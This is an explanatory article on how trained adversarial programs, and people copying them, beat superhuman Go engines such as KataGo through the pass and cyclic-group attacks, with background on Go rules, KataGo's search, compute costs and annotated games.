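# How amateurs and weak programs beat superhuman Go engines

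## Go, KataGo and what "superhuman" means

Go is a board game in which two players compete to control more of the board. It began in China more than 2,500 years ago, and more than 20 million people play it, most of them in East Asia. Since the second half of the 2010s, the best Go programs, or engines, have been stronger than any human. KataGo, which the programmer David Wu released in 2019, is the strongest of those that anyone can download and run. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program, the adversary, that was trained only to beat KataGo and did so in almost every game. Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that novices beat it.

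### The rules

Go players place stones on the 361 intersections, or points, of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black plays first and the players alternate. A stone never moves once placed, but the opponent can capture it. Two points are adjacent if a line joins them directly; diagonal neighbours do not count. Stones of one colour connected through adjacent points form a group, and the empty points adjacent to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes all its stones from the board. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three on the edge and two in the corner.

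After each move, the player first removes enemy stones that have no liberties, then checks their own. A player may therefore place a stone on a point where it has no liberties if doing so captures enemy stones. If it captures nothing, the move is suicide, which most rulesets forbid.

This rule leads to the idea of life, which matters more than any other for what follows. For example, Black might have a group in the lower left corner of the board with stones on A2, B2, C2, D2, D1 and B1, where letters mark columns and numbers mark rows. If White has surrounded it from outside, its only liberties are the empty points A1 and C1. White cannot play on A1, because the stone would have no liberties and Black would still have one on C1, and cannot play on C1 for the same reason. To capture the group, White would have to fill both points at once. Players call such separate inner points eyes. A group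 with two eyes is alive, meaning the opponent cannot capture it.

Now take away the stone on B1. The group encloses three empty points in a row, and everything depends on whose turn it is. If Black plays B1, there are two eyes again and the group lives. If White plays B1 first, Black can no longer divide the space, and White can reduce the group to one liberty and then fill it. Judging life and death means reading ahead in this way, often through dozens of moves and with several groups short of liberties at once. (In a position called seki, stones survive without two eyes because neither side can afford to move first.)

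The rules that KataGo follows include a stricter definition of a living group. A group is pass-alive if its owner could pass on every turn and still keep it. The corner group with two eyes is pass-alive. Most groups that players call alive in the middle of a game are not. They survive because their owner can answer each threat in time, and a player who misses a threat loses the group.

The superko rule also forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position. Without it, when Black captures a single stone, White could sometimes immediately capture the capturing stone and restore the earlier position, and the players could repeat this forever. White must instead play elsewhere first, preferably making a threat that Black has to answer, and may then recapture.

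A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. According to lecture notes from the University of Alberta, a player's score under area scoring is the number of points of their own colour plus the empty points that reach only that colour. Japanese rules instead count surrounded territory plus prisoners, which the British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules* calls territory scoring. The two methods usually give the same winner. Because Black gains from moving first, White receives compensation points, called komi. Wang and colleagues set komi at 6.5, and the half point rules out a draw.

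Two human players stop when both can see the outcome, agree which stones are dead, and remove them before counting. The experiments on KataGo used Tromp–Taylor rules, a short formal ruleset for computer play, under which players don't agree on dead stones and every stone left on the board counts. Wang and colleagues modified the rules to clear stones stranded inside an opponent's pass-alive area, but a player who passes too early can still lose a won game. KataGo was trained on many rulesets, with the settings as part of the network's input. Wu estimated that Tromp–Taylor rules made up between a few per cent and a fifth of the training data, more than any other ruleset.

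### Ranks and handicaps

Go beginners start at around 30 kyu and progress to 1 kyu as they improve. The next rank is 1 dan, and amateur ranks go up to 7 dan. Professionals have their own scale, from 1 to 9 dan.

Ranks translate into handicap stones, which the weaker player, taking Black, places on the board before play starts. Under American Go Association rules, White then makes the first move. One amateur rank is worth about one stone, so a 3 dan who gives a 1 dan two stones should win about half the games. The usual maximum is nine stones, which lets players of very unequal strength have a close game. Professional ranks are much closer together, with two or three stones separating 1 dan from 9 dan. No organization calibrates ranks worldwide, and a player may hold different ranks in different countries or on different servers.

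Writers on this subject use "amateur" for two very different people. The research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the winning strategy as simple enough for "an amateur human player" to copy. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, was the first to do so. Wang and colleagues call him a Go expert in their paper. He is not a professional, but he plays at about 6 dan, close to the top of the amateur scale. The "human amateur" who beats the adversary in the same paper is another author, a novice who barely plays. The adversary itself ranked around 17 kyu on the public Go server KGS, the level of a casual player and some twenty-two ranks below Pelrine. From here on, "amateur" means the strong player and "novice" the weak one.

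### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a board position and the moves that led to it, and has two main outputs. The policy head gives each possible next move a probability, which is higher for moves that look good at a glance. The value head estimates the current player's chance of winning.

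Both heads learn from self-play, in which the engine plays games against itself and searches before each move. Training then adjusts the policy head towards the moves the search settled on, and the value head towards the actual result of the game. A better network makes the next round of searching stronger, which gives the network better examples to learn from. KataGo also has extra heads that predict, for instance, which player will own each point at the end of the game. These speed up learning but play no part in choosing moves.

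KataGo's search builds a tree of possible continuations. The tree starts with a single node, the current position, which the network evaluates. The engine then repeats a routine called a playout until it reaches its search limit. In each playout, it walks down the tree from the current position, choosing a move at each node, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. It adds that position, evaluates it with the network, and updates the average evaluation of every node along the path. The number of positions examined this way, called the number of visits, is the standard measure of how hard the engine searches.

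At each of its own turns in the walk, the engine takes the move with the highest score under this formula:

score of a move = V + α · P · √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

Here V is the average of the value estimates for all positions already examined beyond that move, P is the probability the policy head gives the move, N is the size of the tree below and including the current node, n is the size of the part of it beyond the move, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that have a high P and that the search has visited little. On the opponent's turns the engine subtracts the second term and picks the move with the lowest score, since the opponent wants Black to do badly. An untried move has no average, so KataGo uses the parent position's average and lowers it somewhat, by more if the search has already covered the moves with high P.

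For example, suppose α is 1, V runs from 0 to 1 like a winning chance, and the search has examined 100 positions beyond the present one. Move A has a policy probability of 0.6, 70 visits and an average value of 0.52. Move B has 0.3, 25 visits and 0.55. Move C has 0.1, 5 visits and 0.40. The scores are about 0.60 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.57 for C, so the next playout goes to B, although the policy head gave A twice the probability. If B's average stays higher, B will keep getting visits and may end up with more than A.

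Once KataGo has used up its visit budget, it picks a move at random, weighting each move by n^(1/τ), where n is the move's visit count and τ is a setting called temperature. With τ at 1, the engine in the example would play A 70 per cent of the time; with τ at 0.5, it would do so 88 per cent of the time. Lowering the temperature makes the engine more likely to play the most visited move. An engine with a budget of one visit never grows the tree. It plays from the policy head's output, averaged over rotated and mirrored copies of the board to make the result more stable. Wang and colleagues call this playing without search.

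Search corrects many of the network's errors, but it relies on the value head to evaluate the positions at the tips of the tree and on the policy head to guide which moves it examines. If the value head misjudges a whole family of positions, the search averages those misjudgements until it reads far enough to reach the capture. If the policy head gives a move a probability of one in a thousand, then with α at 1 that move's bonus is only 0.064 after 4,096 visits to other moves, so the search may never examine it.

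### How strong the engine is

Volunteers train KataGo on their own computers. The project's public run began in November 2020, and by the autumn of 2026 some 1,500 contributors had uploaded more than 106 million training games, according to the KataGo training site. The run has produced hundreds of networks, so what "KataGo" refers to changes over time. The first one that matters here is the 2022 KataGo network, which has 40 blocks (stacked groups of layers) and was the strongest with a reliable rating when Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments. A few newer 60-block networks may have been up to 150 rating points stronger, but they had played too few rated games to be sure. The 2022 network was trained on about 57 million self-play games, using at least 15,881 days of computing on a V100, a graphics processor common in data centres at the time. The volunteers' current networks use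 a different architecture, the transformer, and are stronger still.

Wang and colleagues first used two methods to estimate the strength of the 2022 network without search. One was to compare it with players on KGS, where three bots running a slightly earlier network without search ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th. The nearby players whom the researchers could match to European records ranked between 6th and 78th in Europe. This puts the policy head without search at about the level of a top-100 European player. The researchers concede that the comparison is loose, because people play with less focus online than in tournaments, some may cheat with an engine, and anyone can play a bot repeatedly and learn its habits.

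The other way was a chain of comparisons on the Elo scale, a rating system in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. The chain starts from ELF OpenGo, an engine that won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals while examining 80,000 positions, or visits, per move. Wang and colleagues assumed that it would beat the best living player at least nine times in ten, which gives it a rating of about 4,245 against that player's 3,845. They added 150 points for ELF's final version, which an early KataGo network had roughly equalled. The 2022 network, playing without search, won 27 of 3,200 games against that early network using 1,600 visits, which puts it some 823 points lower. The difference between 1,600 and 80,000 visits is worth another 834 points. Subtracting both gaps gives the 2022 network without search a rating of about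 2,738, the level of a weak professional.

In the body of their paper, the same researchers call the network without search "competitive with top professionals", but their appendix supports a lower estimate. The network's rating of 2,738 is about 1,100 points below the world's best player, and the KGS comparison puts it level with strong European players, not the world elite.

Searching 8 playouts per move adds about 325 points to the 2022 network's rating and puts it in the world's top 500. Beyond 128 playouts it is superhuman by this estimate, and with 512 it is rated about 4,500, over 600 points above the best human. According to the KataGo site, each doubling of speed adds roughly 150 to 250 points. At that rate, the three further doublings to 4,096 visits would raise the rating to around 5,000 or more. Wang and colleagues describe the network at that setting as much stronger than the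 best human players.

These figures are less certain than they look. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, an unbeaten run of 20 games supports a win rate of at least 83 per cent against players of that class, not 90. The gains from search come from games between KataGo networks, and the project warns that such ratings may be slightly too high because the networks play only each other. Most importantly, adding up gaps along a chain assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A will also beat C. The adversary breaks that assumption. Still, the margin at 4,096 visits is more than 1,000 points, so errors of several hundred would not change the conclusion, and the first links in the chain are direct results, since ELF beat the professionals and KataGo's early network beat ELF.

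"Superhuman" means stronger than the best human players in ordinary games, where both sides try to play well. Exploitability measures how much a player would lose to the best possible counter-strategy, compared with perfect play, and a player with a high rating can still be very exploitable. Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many for any program to play perfectly, so Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo had weaknesses. They did not know whether an attacker could find one with much less computing than it had taken to train KataGo, since self-play should already have removed the weaknesses that are easy to find.

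## Experiments that trained programs to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues' project grew out of one board position that team member Michael Dennis had built by hand. Black's stones stand in columns with gaps between them, and a large white group lies to the right. Black can always win by a rule that a beginner could follow. If White plays between two black groups, Black connects those two at once; otherwise Black connects any two that are still apart. Once all the black groups are connected, White's large group cannot escape, and Black captures it. When KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 40 per cent of the games. The researchers guess that this happens because the plan, though simple, is long, and a single missed reply ruins it.

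A position like this would not come up in a real game. It shows that the engine has blind spots, but to exploit one, an opponent must steer the game there with ordinary moves while the engine tries to win. The team therefore set out to train a player that could do this.

### What the attacker can see and do

The team took its threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows and may do, from work that one member, Adam Gleave, had published with other colleagues in 2020. Gleave and those colleagues trained adversaries against programs that controlled simulated robots. Those programs were weaker than humans, and an adversary could often win just by provoking small changes in a program's behavior. KataGo is a harder target because it chooses among separate moves and plays far above human level.

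In the Go version, the attacker is one of the two players and tries to win under the normal rules. Two assumptions favour it. First, the victim's network does not change while the attacker trains, just as a downloaded engine does not change between games. Second, the attacker has gray-box access, so it can run the victim's network on any position and read the outputs, but cannot read the weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts). Anyone who can run a copy of an engine has this access. KataGo's weights are public, but the researchers did not let the attacker read them, so the method would also work on an engine whose owner kept the weights secret.

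A successful attack had to do more than win, because anyone could beat KataGo by training a copy of it for longer or by letting the copy search more deeply than its opponent. The researchers measured the computing that the adversary needed, both in training and in play, alongside its win rate. They also looked for non-transitivity, meaning that the victim should beat some ordinary player who in turn beats the adversary. A new training method that produced a stronger engine than KataGo with a fraction of the computing would not have qualified, because such an engine would win by playing better Go and not by exploiting a particular weakness.

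### Victim-play

In victim-play, the adversary plays all its training games against the fixed victim and learns only from positions where it is the adversary's turn to move. Training on the victim's turns as well would have taught it to copy the victim.

The adversary's network starts with random weights. Starting from the victim's weights would have broken the gray-box rule, and the researchers expected a random start to encourage exploration, whereas a copy might just have become a slightly better KataGo. The adversary's network has 6 blocks to the victim's 40, so evaluating a position takes about a fiftieth of the computing. Otherwise, the training program is KataGo's own, including its hand-made input features.

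A random network loses almost every game against a strong engine, so it gets little information from the results. KataGo's extra heads help because they can learn from losses as well as wins. A curriculum, in which the adversary faces a sequence of ever stronger victims, also helps. The KataGo project publishes its old networks, so the researchers could begin with an early, weak one and switch to a later one each time the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. Once the adversary had reached the 2022 KataGo network, they could make the victim stronger still by giving it more visits.

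The search also had to change. An ordinary engine's search models the opponent as a copy of the engine, which is correct in self-play. An adversary that searched this way would model the victim as a weak, half-trained adversary. The team therefore modified Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the kind of search KataGo uses, to predict the victim's moves with the victim's own network. Their version, Adversarial MCTS, picks the adversary's moves by the usual formula and draws the victim's replies at random, using the probabilities from the victim's policy head.

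Suppose the adversary can threaten a large group, only one reply saves it, and the victim's policy head gives that reply a probability of 0.1. An ordinary search looks for the opponent's best move, so it would soon find the saving reply and rate the threat as worthless. In the modified search, the group dies in about nine walks out of ten, so the search rates the threat highly. The adversary therefore learns to value moves that work against this opponent, whether or not they would work against a good one.

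The visit counts and average values in the formula are also changed to leave out positions where the victim is to move, unless the game has ended there. This is probably because the adversary's network never trains on such positions, so its estimates for them would be unreliable.

The "sample" variant draws the victim's replies from its policy head. This exactly models a victim that plays without search, except that it omits the averaging over rotated and mirrored boards, which another version includes with slightly more computation. The sample variant underestimates a victim that searches, because search sometimes finds a reply to which the policy head gives a low probability. The "recursive" variant removes this error by running the victim's complete search at every position where the victim is to move, so the adversary's computation grows in proportion to the victim's visits. An adversary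 that examines 600 positions per move against a victim with 4,096 visits would need about 2.5 million network evaluations for each move.

The researchers trained their adversaries with the sampling variant, which needs less computation, and used the recursive variant to test how much sampling weakened them. An earlier, weaker adversary won all its test games against victims with modest search when it used recursion, but fewer when it used sampling. Recursion did not help the finished adversary against victims with up to 128 visits, because it already won nearly every game with sampling. In harder cases, a partial simulation of the victim's search may be enough. The researchers took five positions in which the adversary had thrown away a won game against a victim with far more search, and limited the number of visits the recursive variant could use to simulate that victim. It found the right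 move in two of the positions with 10 simulated visits, in three with 100, and in all five with 100,000.

### The pass attack

The first run trained an adversary against KataGo networks playing without search. It faced six networks in turn, from one about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training up to the 2022 network, and moved on whenever it won more than half its games. After about 92,000 games, or 20.4 days of computing on a V100 GPU, it won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the 2022 network without search. Its training used 0.13 per cent of the computing that had gone into that network.

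The adversary wins these games by getting the victim to pass too early. It secures one corner of the board and scatters stones through the rest, which the victim dominates. A human would call the scattered stones dead and the game lost for the adversary. The victim passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under Tromp–Taylor rules, dead stones stay on the board and empty areas that touch both colours count for neither player. The victim therefore scores almost nothing beyond its own stones, while the adversary's corner counts in full.

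The victim badly misjudges these positions. In 250 games that the researchers examined, it passed and lost 247 times, and it won the three games in which it did not pass. After its last move on the board, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5 per cent. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points and lost by about 86. The adversary's much smaller neural network predicted its own win rate almost exactly, so a network can learn to judge such positions. The researchers conjecture that the victim had seen too few games of this kind in self-play.

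A little search is enough to defend against the pass attack. The adversary's win rate fell to 15 per cent when the victim had 8 visits. The recursive variant raised it to 88 per cent, but won only 8 per cent of games at 16 visits, and the attack no longer worked at 32. Giving the adversary more visits did not help. The pass attack therefore beat an engine at about the level of a weak professional, but never a superhuman one.

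Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) objected to how the adversary's wins were scored. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, they pointed out that players normally apply Tromp–Taylor counting only after capturing all the dead stones. They argued that the adversary still loses to KataGo under any realistic judgement of the final position.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it was set to play by and had trained on. Some readers had blamed the losses on KataGo's features for playing against people, such as a setting that encourages it to pass once a game looks decided, but the researchers had switched those features off. The reply shows that passing was a mistake, because KataGo could have played on and won. But as Lan and his colleagues argued, the adversary's wins are not evidence about fighting on the board, where KataGo had won everything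 except a corner.

The researchers then blocked the passing trick and attacked again. They patched KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory. The patch also stopped KataGo from playing inside that territory, where it might fill its own liberties and lose the stones. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched 2022 network.

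The patch is crude. It makes the engine play on long after a game is decided, which would annoy a human opponent, and it weakens the engine slightly. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one without search, and 461 of 1,000 when both had 2,048 visits, a deficit of about 30 rating points. The patch also creates a new weakness in seki, a standoff in which whichever side moves first loses its stones. In one such position the unpatched engine passes and wins by 8.5 points. The patched engine, which may not pass, has to play into the seki, where it loses its stones and then the game by 25.5 points. The researchers found this when they trained another adversary that started from the weights of an early KataGo network. That program learned to set up sekis, and it lost to the unpatched engine.

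### The cyclic attack

For the second main run, the researchers repeated the method against the patched engine, again starting from random weights. The 28-stage curriculum began with a very early 6-block KataGo network and moved through ten stronger ones, ending with the 2022 network without search. It then raised the victim's visits step by step from 2 to 131,072. From the first stage with search onwards, the adversary had to win 75 per cent of its games before moving on.

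The resulting program, the original cyclic adversary, lures the engine into building a cyclic group, a set of connected stones that forms a closed ring around other stones, and then captures the whole ring. It plays with 600 visits per move. It won all 1,048 games against the patched network playing without search, and 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7 per cent) against the patched network playing with 4,096 visits, a superhuman setting.

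The adversary might have learned to exploit the patch rather than the engine, as the seki specialist did, so the researchers also played it against the unpatched engine. It won all 1,000 games without search and 973 of 1,000 at 4,096 visits. The latter win rate is slightly higher than against the patched version, so the patch cannot be the cause. The scoring objection also fails, because the researchers checked that none of the adversary's no-search wins against the patched engine came from the passing trick, and a captured group is gone under any scoring method. David Wu, KataGo's author, independently confirmed both the passing weakness and the cyclic one.

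The adversary learned this strategy in stages. A strong Go player on the team reviewed sample games from throughout the run and found no consistent plan in the early ones, only captures that depended on the weak networks miscounting liberties. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary reliably beat the stronger networks when they played without search. It did so by attacking large groups that were short of liberties, most of which were not cyclic. It still won almost no games against opponents using 4,096 visits, because its traps were only a move or so deep and a modest search reads that far. From about 270 million steps it mostly targeted cyclic groups. It started to beat engines that search only near 500 million steps, when it had learned to make the capture inevitable several moves in advance.

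As the adversary improved against the strong networks, its win rate fell against the weakest one, the 6-block network from the start of the curriculum. The team's analyst thinks this happened because the weak network plays many unnecessary defensive moves when it is ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these happen to save the group. The stronger networks rate such moves as wasteful and don't play them. He doesn't think the weak network recognized the traps. Other tests also showed that attacks work better against some networks than others. An adversary trained against an earlier network and one trained against the 2022 network each did better against its own training opponent than against the other's.

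The attack doesn't depend on deep reading by the adversary. Against the patched engine with 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits per move, and more search brought no improvement and may have done some harm. The researchers had trained it on boards from 7 by 7 upwards, but it won only on boards of at least 12 by 12, which are also the sizes on which it built rings.

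### What the attack cost

Training the original cyclic adversary took 2,223 V100 days, or about six years on a single card. The researchers put this at 14 per cent of the computing used to train the 2022 KataGo network. They had to estimate KataGo's total because volunteers did much of the work and nobody kept a full record of the hardware. The project had documented 6,730 V100 days for an earlier network trained on 1.23 billion rows of data, and scaling this up to the 2022 network's 2.90 billion rows gives 15,881 days. Later rows probably took more computing than earlier ones, since they came from larger networks and deeper searches. If so, the true total is higher and the adversary's share is below 14 per cent. But KataGo also reuses earlier evaluations during its searches, and if it did this much more in the later period, the estimated total could be too high.

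The adversary needed less than 2 per cent as many games as KataGo had played, about 1 million against 57 million. The gap between the two percentages comes from the end of the curriculum, where the victim examined thousands of positions before each move and every game became very expensive. Much of that expense bought little at 4,096 visits:

| Training of the cyclic adversary (V100 days) | Share of KataGo's training | Wins against the patched engine at 4,096 visits |
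|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 14.0% | 95.7% |

The last thousand days went into beating victims with more search than that.

KataGo had played tens of millions of games against itself without removing the weakness. A program with a far smaller network, trained from scratch, found it using about 14 per cent of the compute that had gone into training KataGo. That much compute is still out of reach for most hobbyists.

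### Simpler attacks and other engines

The researchers tested whether any sufficiently strange play would confuse an engine trained only on sensible games. They used four programs that follow fixed rules and do not learn. The first plays random legal moves along the outermost free line of the board. The second fills the same points in order, so its stones form a spiral. The third plays random legal moves anywhere, and the fourth copies the opponent's last move, mirrored across the diagonal. Each program passes if the opponent has passed and passing would win.

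Playing White against the unpatched 2022 network without search, the program that plays along the edge won 45 per cent of its games. Against an older KataGo network, also without search, the edge program and the random program won every game. These wins mostly relied on early passing and on the compensation points that White receives, and the programs almost never won with Black. The pass adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points. With 4 visits, the 2022 network was safe from all four programs. Once patched, it was safe from them even without search, except for very rare losses to the mirroring program.

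Strange play alone explains part of the pass attack's success but almost none of the cyclic attack's. KataGo easily beats opponents that play random or mirrored moves, yet it lost 1,048 games in a row to the trained adversary, so the training must have found a more specific weakness.

The researchers then tested whether other engines shared KataGo's weakness. They played the original cyclic adversary, without further training, against ELF OpenGo, with 80,000 visits per move, and Leela Zero, another open-source engine of the AlphaZero type, with up to 40,000. Both settings should be superhuman, since each engine won most of its games against the 2022 KataGo network with 128 visits. The adversary was at a disadvantage because its search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies.

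The program won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent). With so few wins, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 12 per cent for Leela Zero and 1 to 8 per cent for ELF. The best human players almost never beat these engines, and a program at the level of a casual player should never win, so the engines evidently share the weakness to some degree. But the program is a poor practical attack on an unfamiliar engine, and people who later learned the method did much better with it.

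### Other attacks on Go engines

Another team was working on nearly the same method at the same time. Timbers, Bard and colleagues, in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), wanted a way to measure how an agent does against its worst possible opponent. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, they fix the agent under test and look for its best response, the strategy that scores highest against it. Exploitability is the average of what the best response earns in the two seats:

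exploitability = ½ · (value of the best response playing first + value of the best response playing second)

A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. A perfect player has an exploitability of 0, and an agent that the best response always beats has an exploitability of 1. Nobody can compute the best response in a game as large as Go, but finding a good response to a fixed agent is an ordinary learning problem, and a trained attacker's results give a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. If an attacker plays half its games as each colour and wins a share w of the total, exploitability is at least 2w − 1, so a 90 per cent win rate gives a bound of 0.8. The original cyclic adversary's games against the unpatched engine at 4,096 visits give a bound of about 0.95 if they were evenly split between the colours.

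Timbers and colleagues trained the attacker with a search that, like the sample variant, takes the opponent's replies from the opponent's own policy head. On small games where exact answers are available, the method usually recovered at least 95 per cent of the best response's value. They then tested it in Go against two versions of AlphaZero whose value heads had learned in different ways. One version won only 23 per cent of its games against the other, a gap of about 207 rating points, but it was harder to attack. With both agents running 800 simulations per move, the attacker won about 20 per cent of its games against the weaker version and about 40 per cent against the stronger.

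Those two figures show that the agents ranked differently by playing strength than by resistance to this attack, but they don't measure exploitability. An attacker that wins fewer than half its games gives a bound below zero, and a copy of the agent would do better. The attack's win rate reached "around 90%" after the researchers added a curriculum that started with a victim running one simulation per move and worked up to 800. Wang and colleagues read the published curves as showing a 90 per cent win rate against AlphaZero without search and 65 per cent at 800 visits.

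That victim's strength is uncertain because it was a private copy of AlphaZero that had never played KataGo or a human. Wang and colleagues compared it with other programs of known strength and estimated its rating at between about 3,170 and 3,810, while the best human had 3,845. A separate chain of comparisons through the older AlphaGo programs put it slightly above Lee Sedol, who had lost 4–1 to one of those programs. Depending on the estimate, the victim was somewhere in the world's top 300 or just superhuman. Wang and colleagues' own cyclic adversary beat KataGo, which is clearly superhuman and which anyone can download to check the result. The two projects otherwise support each other, since separate teams using much the same method on separately trained engines both found that a specialist program could beat an opponent from the AlphaZero family most of the time.

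Lan and colleagues attacked engines by adding one or two meaningless stones to positions from game records. They counted a stone as meaningless if playing it instead of passing changed the winning chance, as estimated by KataGo with 800 simulations, by no more than 0.1. An attack succeeded if the engine under test judged the original position correctly but, after the extra stones, misjudged the winning chance by at least 0.5 or chose a move that lowered it by at least that much.

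In one example, Black can kill a large white group by playing E1, and KataGo found this move with 50 simulations. After the researchers added meaningless stones at B19 and P1, KataGo instead played E11 to save four of its own stones, giving up the far larger gain of killing the white group.

A typical game offers about 600,000 such changes, so the researchers needed shortcuts. They worked backwards from the end of each game, because a stone that matters late in a game would normally have mattered earlier too, and they filtered out over 99 per cent of the candidates before using the examiner. In 92 per cent of 99 games between professionals or strong programs, adding two stones to some position made KataGo's network, without search, choose a losing move. Search made KataGo harder to fool here too. When it used 50 simulations on 19 self-play games of AlphaGo Zero, the attack on its evaluation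 succeeded in 58 per cent of the games and the attack on its choice of move in 68 per cent. Three amateur players checked 100 examples and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 per cent of them. They recognised all the bad moves by a network without search, but only 70 per cent of those by engines with search.

Lan and colleagues traced many of these errors to the network's dependence on the most recent moves. When they averaged the policy head's output over two orderings of the same moves, the two-stone attack's success rate against KataGo without search fell from 100 to 89 per cent, and the one-stone attack's fell from 84 to 58 per cent.

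The method finds real errors, but no opponent could use it to win a game, because adding a black stone and a white stone means choosing a move for each side. Wang and colleagues remark that an attacker who could choose the engine's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. They add that the altered positions are unrealistic in a way the network can detect, because the move history implies that the engine has just made a pointless move. An error in such a position is a failure to generalise to unusual input, and it doesn't show whether the engine would ever reach that position in a game.

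Lan and colleagues acknowledged that they could identify bad positions but had not been able to guide the engine to them systematically. They suggested training an agent against a particular engine to do so, noted that the pass adversary was an attempt at this that failed under realistic judgement, and called it an open problem. The original cyclic adversary, which came later, leads a superhuman KataGo into positions that the engine misjudges, through moves that both players choose for themselves, and wins by capturing stones.

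## Game records and network readings: how the cyclic attack works

The research team published records of many of the adversary's games, and Kellin Pelrine, the team's 6-dan player, annotated one he considered typical. In that game, an earlier version of the original cyclic adversary, from 498 million training steps, played White with 600 visits per move. The patched 2022 KataGo network played Black with 1,600 visits per move, a superhuman setting. White won by 83.5 points after 298 moves, according to *Game analysis*, the page of the team's website that holds the record.

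### One game in stages

White opens badly. Before move 10, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent, and Pelrine agreed that a human in KataGo's position would also have a large advantage in a high-level match.

At move 20, the adversary, playing White, begins to build a small group in one quarter of the board. The group forms a two-by-two block, which players call a square four, and would normally be judged dead. The adversary does this in game after game. Elsewhere it plays low, mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, and lets KataGo dominate the centre. Pelrine suspects that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it leaves many of White's moves there unanswered.

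KataGo surrounds the small group, as most players would, and its stones join into a ring around the dead stones. This ring is the cyclic group. Such a ring is normally safe. Its owner can leave the dead stones where they are, and the ring can usually connect to other friendly stones or make two eyes.

Starting at move 74, White places stones around the outside of the ring, in the upper left, and over more than a hundred moves gradually cuts it off from the rest of Black's position. The ring then lies between these stones and the dead White stones inside it. If it cannot make two eyes, it must escape or win a capturing race, in which each side fills the other's liberties and the first group to run out comes off the board.

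KataGo, playing Black, could have saved the ring with a single ordinary move at any point up to move 189, and would then have won by a huge margin. It played elsewhere at move 189, and after that it could not save the ring. (The paper's text gives move 189 to the adversary, but Black plays the odd-numbered moves, and the diagram's caption treats the move as KataGo's.) The game went on for another 109 moves, but Black had no chance of making up the loss.

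Wang and colleagues write that the saving moves would be trivial for any human who plays at KataGo's usual level, and that someone with a few months' experience or less might find them. This is a strong player's opinion and was not tested on beginners, but it is plausible. Beginners learn early to check whether a large group has two eyes or a way out, and to count its liberties if it has neither. To count a ring's liberties, they follow the stones round once and stop where they started.

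The last chance to save the ring usually comes several moves before the capture. The researchers took 25 random games that this version of the adversary had won, found the last move at which KataGo could still have won, and counted the moves from there to the fastest possible capture. The average was 6.4, or about three moves by each player. In 25 wins by the finished adversary over KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.014) and suggests that training against deeper searches led the adversary to set its traps earlier.

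White gives up most of the board in this plan, so the result depends on whether White captures the ring. *Cyclic attack*, another page of the team's website, has sample games against the patched engine at 4,096 visits. They include eight wins for the adversary, by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and two losses, by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

Pelrine also studied ten games that the adversary lost. In each, it had formed a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring at once, or on its next turn with correct play, but it let KataGo save the stones. One reason was that the adversary's search models KataGo as playing without search, so it sometimes predicted that KataGo would not save the stones and delayed the capture. In the other six games, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the ring to another group. These were mostly moves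 that any player with a big lead might make to finish the game safely, so they are weak evidence that KataGo had detected the danger.

### KataGo's estimates during the game

In the games it loses, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate then drops sharply, often one move before the capture.

Wang and colleagues measured this over many games with binary cross-entropy, a standard score for forecasts. A forecast that gave probability p to the actual result scores −ln p, and lower is better. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.69. A forecast of 99 per cent scores 0.01 if it is right and 4.6 if it is wrong. In games that the adversary won against KataGo with 4,096 visits, KataGo's score stayed high for most of the game. It fell close to its usual self-play level only about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

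This score mixes two kinds of error. Up to move 189 of the annotated game, Black was winning with perfect play, and KataGo's forecast was wrong only because KataGo later failed to make the saving move. After move 189 the position was lost, so a high estimate was a misreading of the board. The second kind of error is common. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes KataGo as still confident many moves after it has irreversibly lost.

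In some games the network's estimate of its winning chances swings before it settles. *Game analysis* describes a game that the unpatched 2022 network, playing White with 4,096 visits, lost by 140.5 points. At move 248 its estimated chance of winning was 91 per cent, and at move 250 it was less than 1 per cent. By move 254 it was back above 99 per cent. It fell below 1 per cent again at move 266, returned to 99 per cent at move 268 and dropped for good at move 272, one move before Black captured the ring. The swings happened during a ko fight, a long exchange of threats and recaptures under the superko rule. A plausible explanation is that the search found the capture on some turns and missed it on others, when the estimate returned to the value head's evaluation of the ring.

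The adversary's estimates change much more slowly and are less confident. The two value heads learned from different games, which probably accounts for much of the contrast. KataGo's head estimates who wins if KataGo plays both sides, while the adversary's allows for the mistakes KataGo is likely to make. At move 150 of the annotated game, White would lose to a competent opponent but has good prospects against KataGo.

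### Comparing activations

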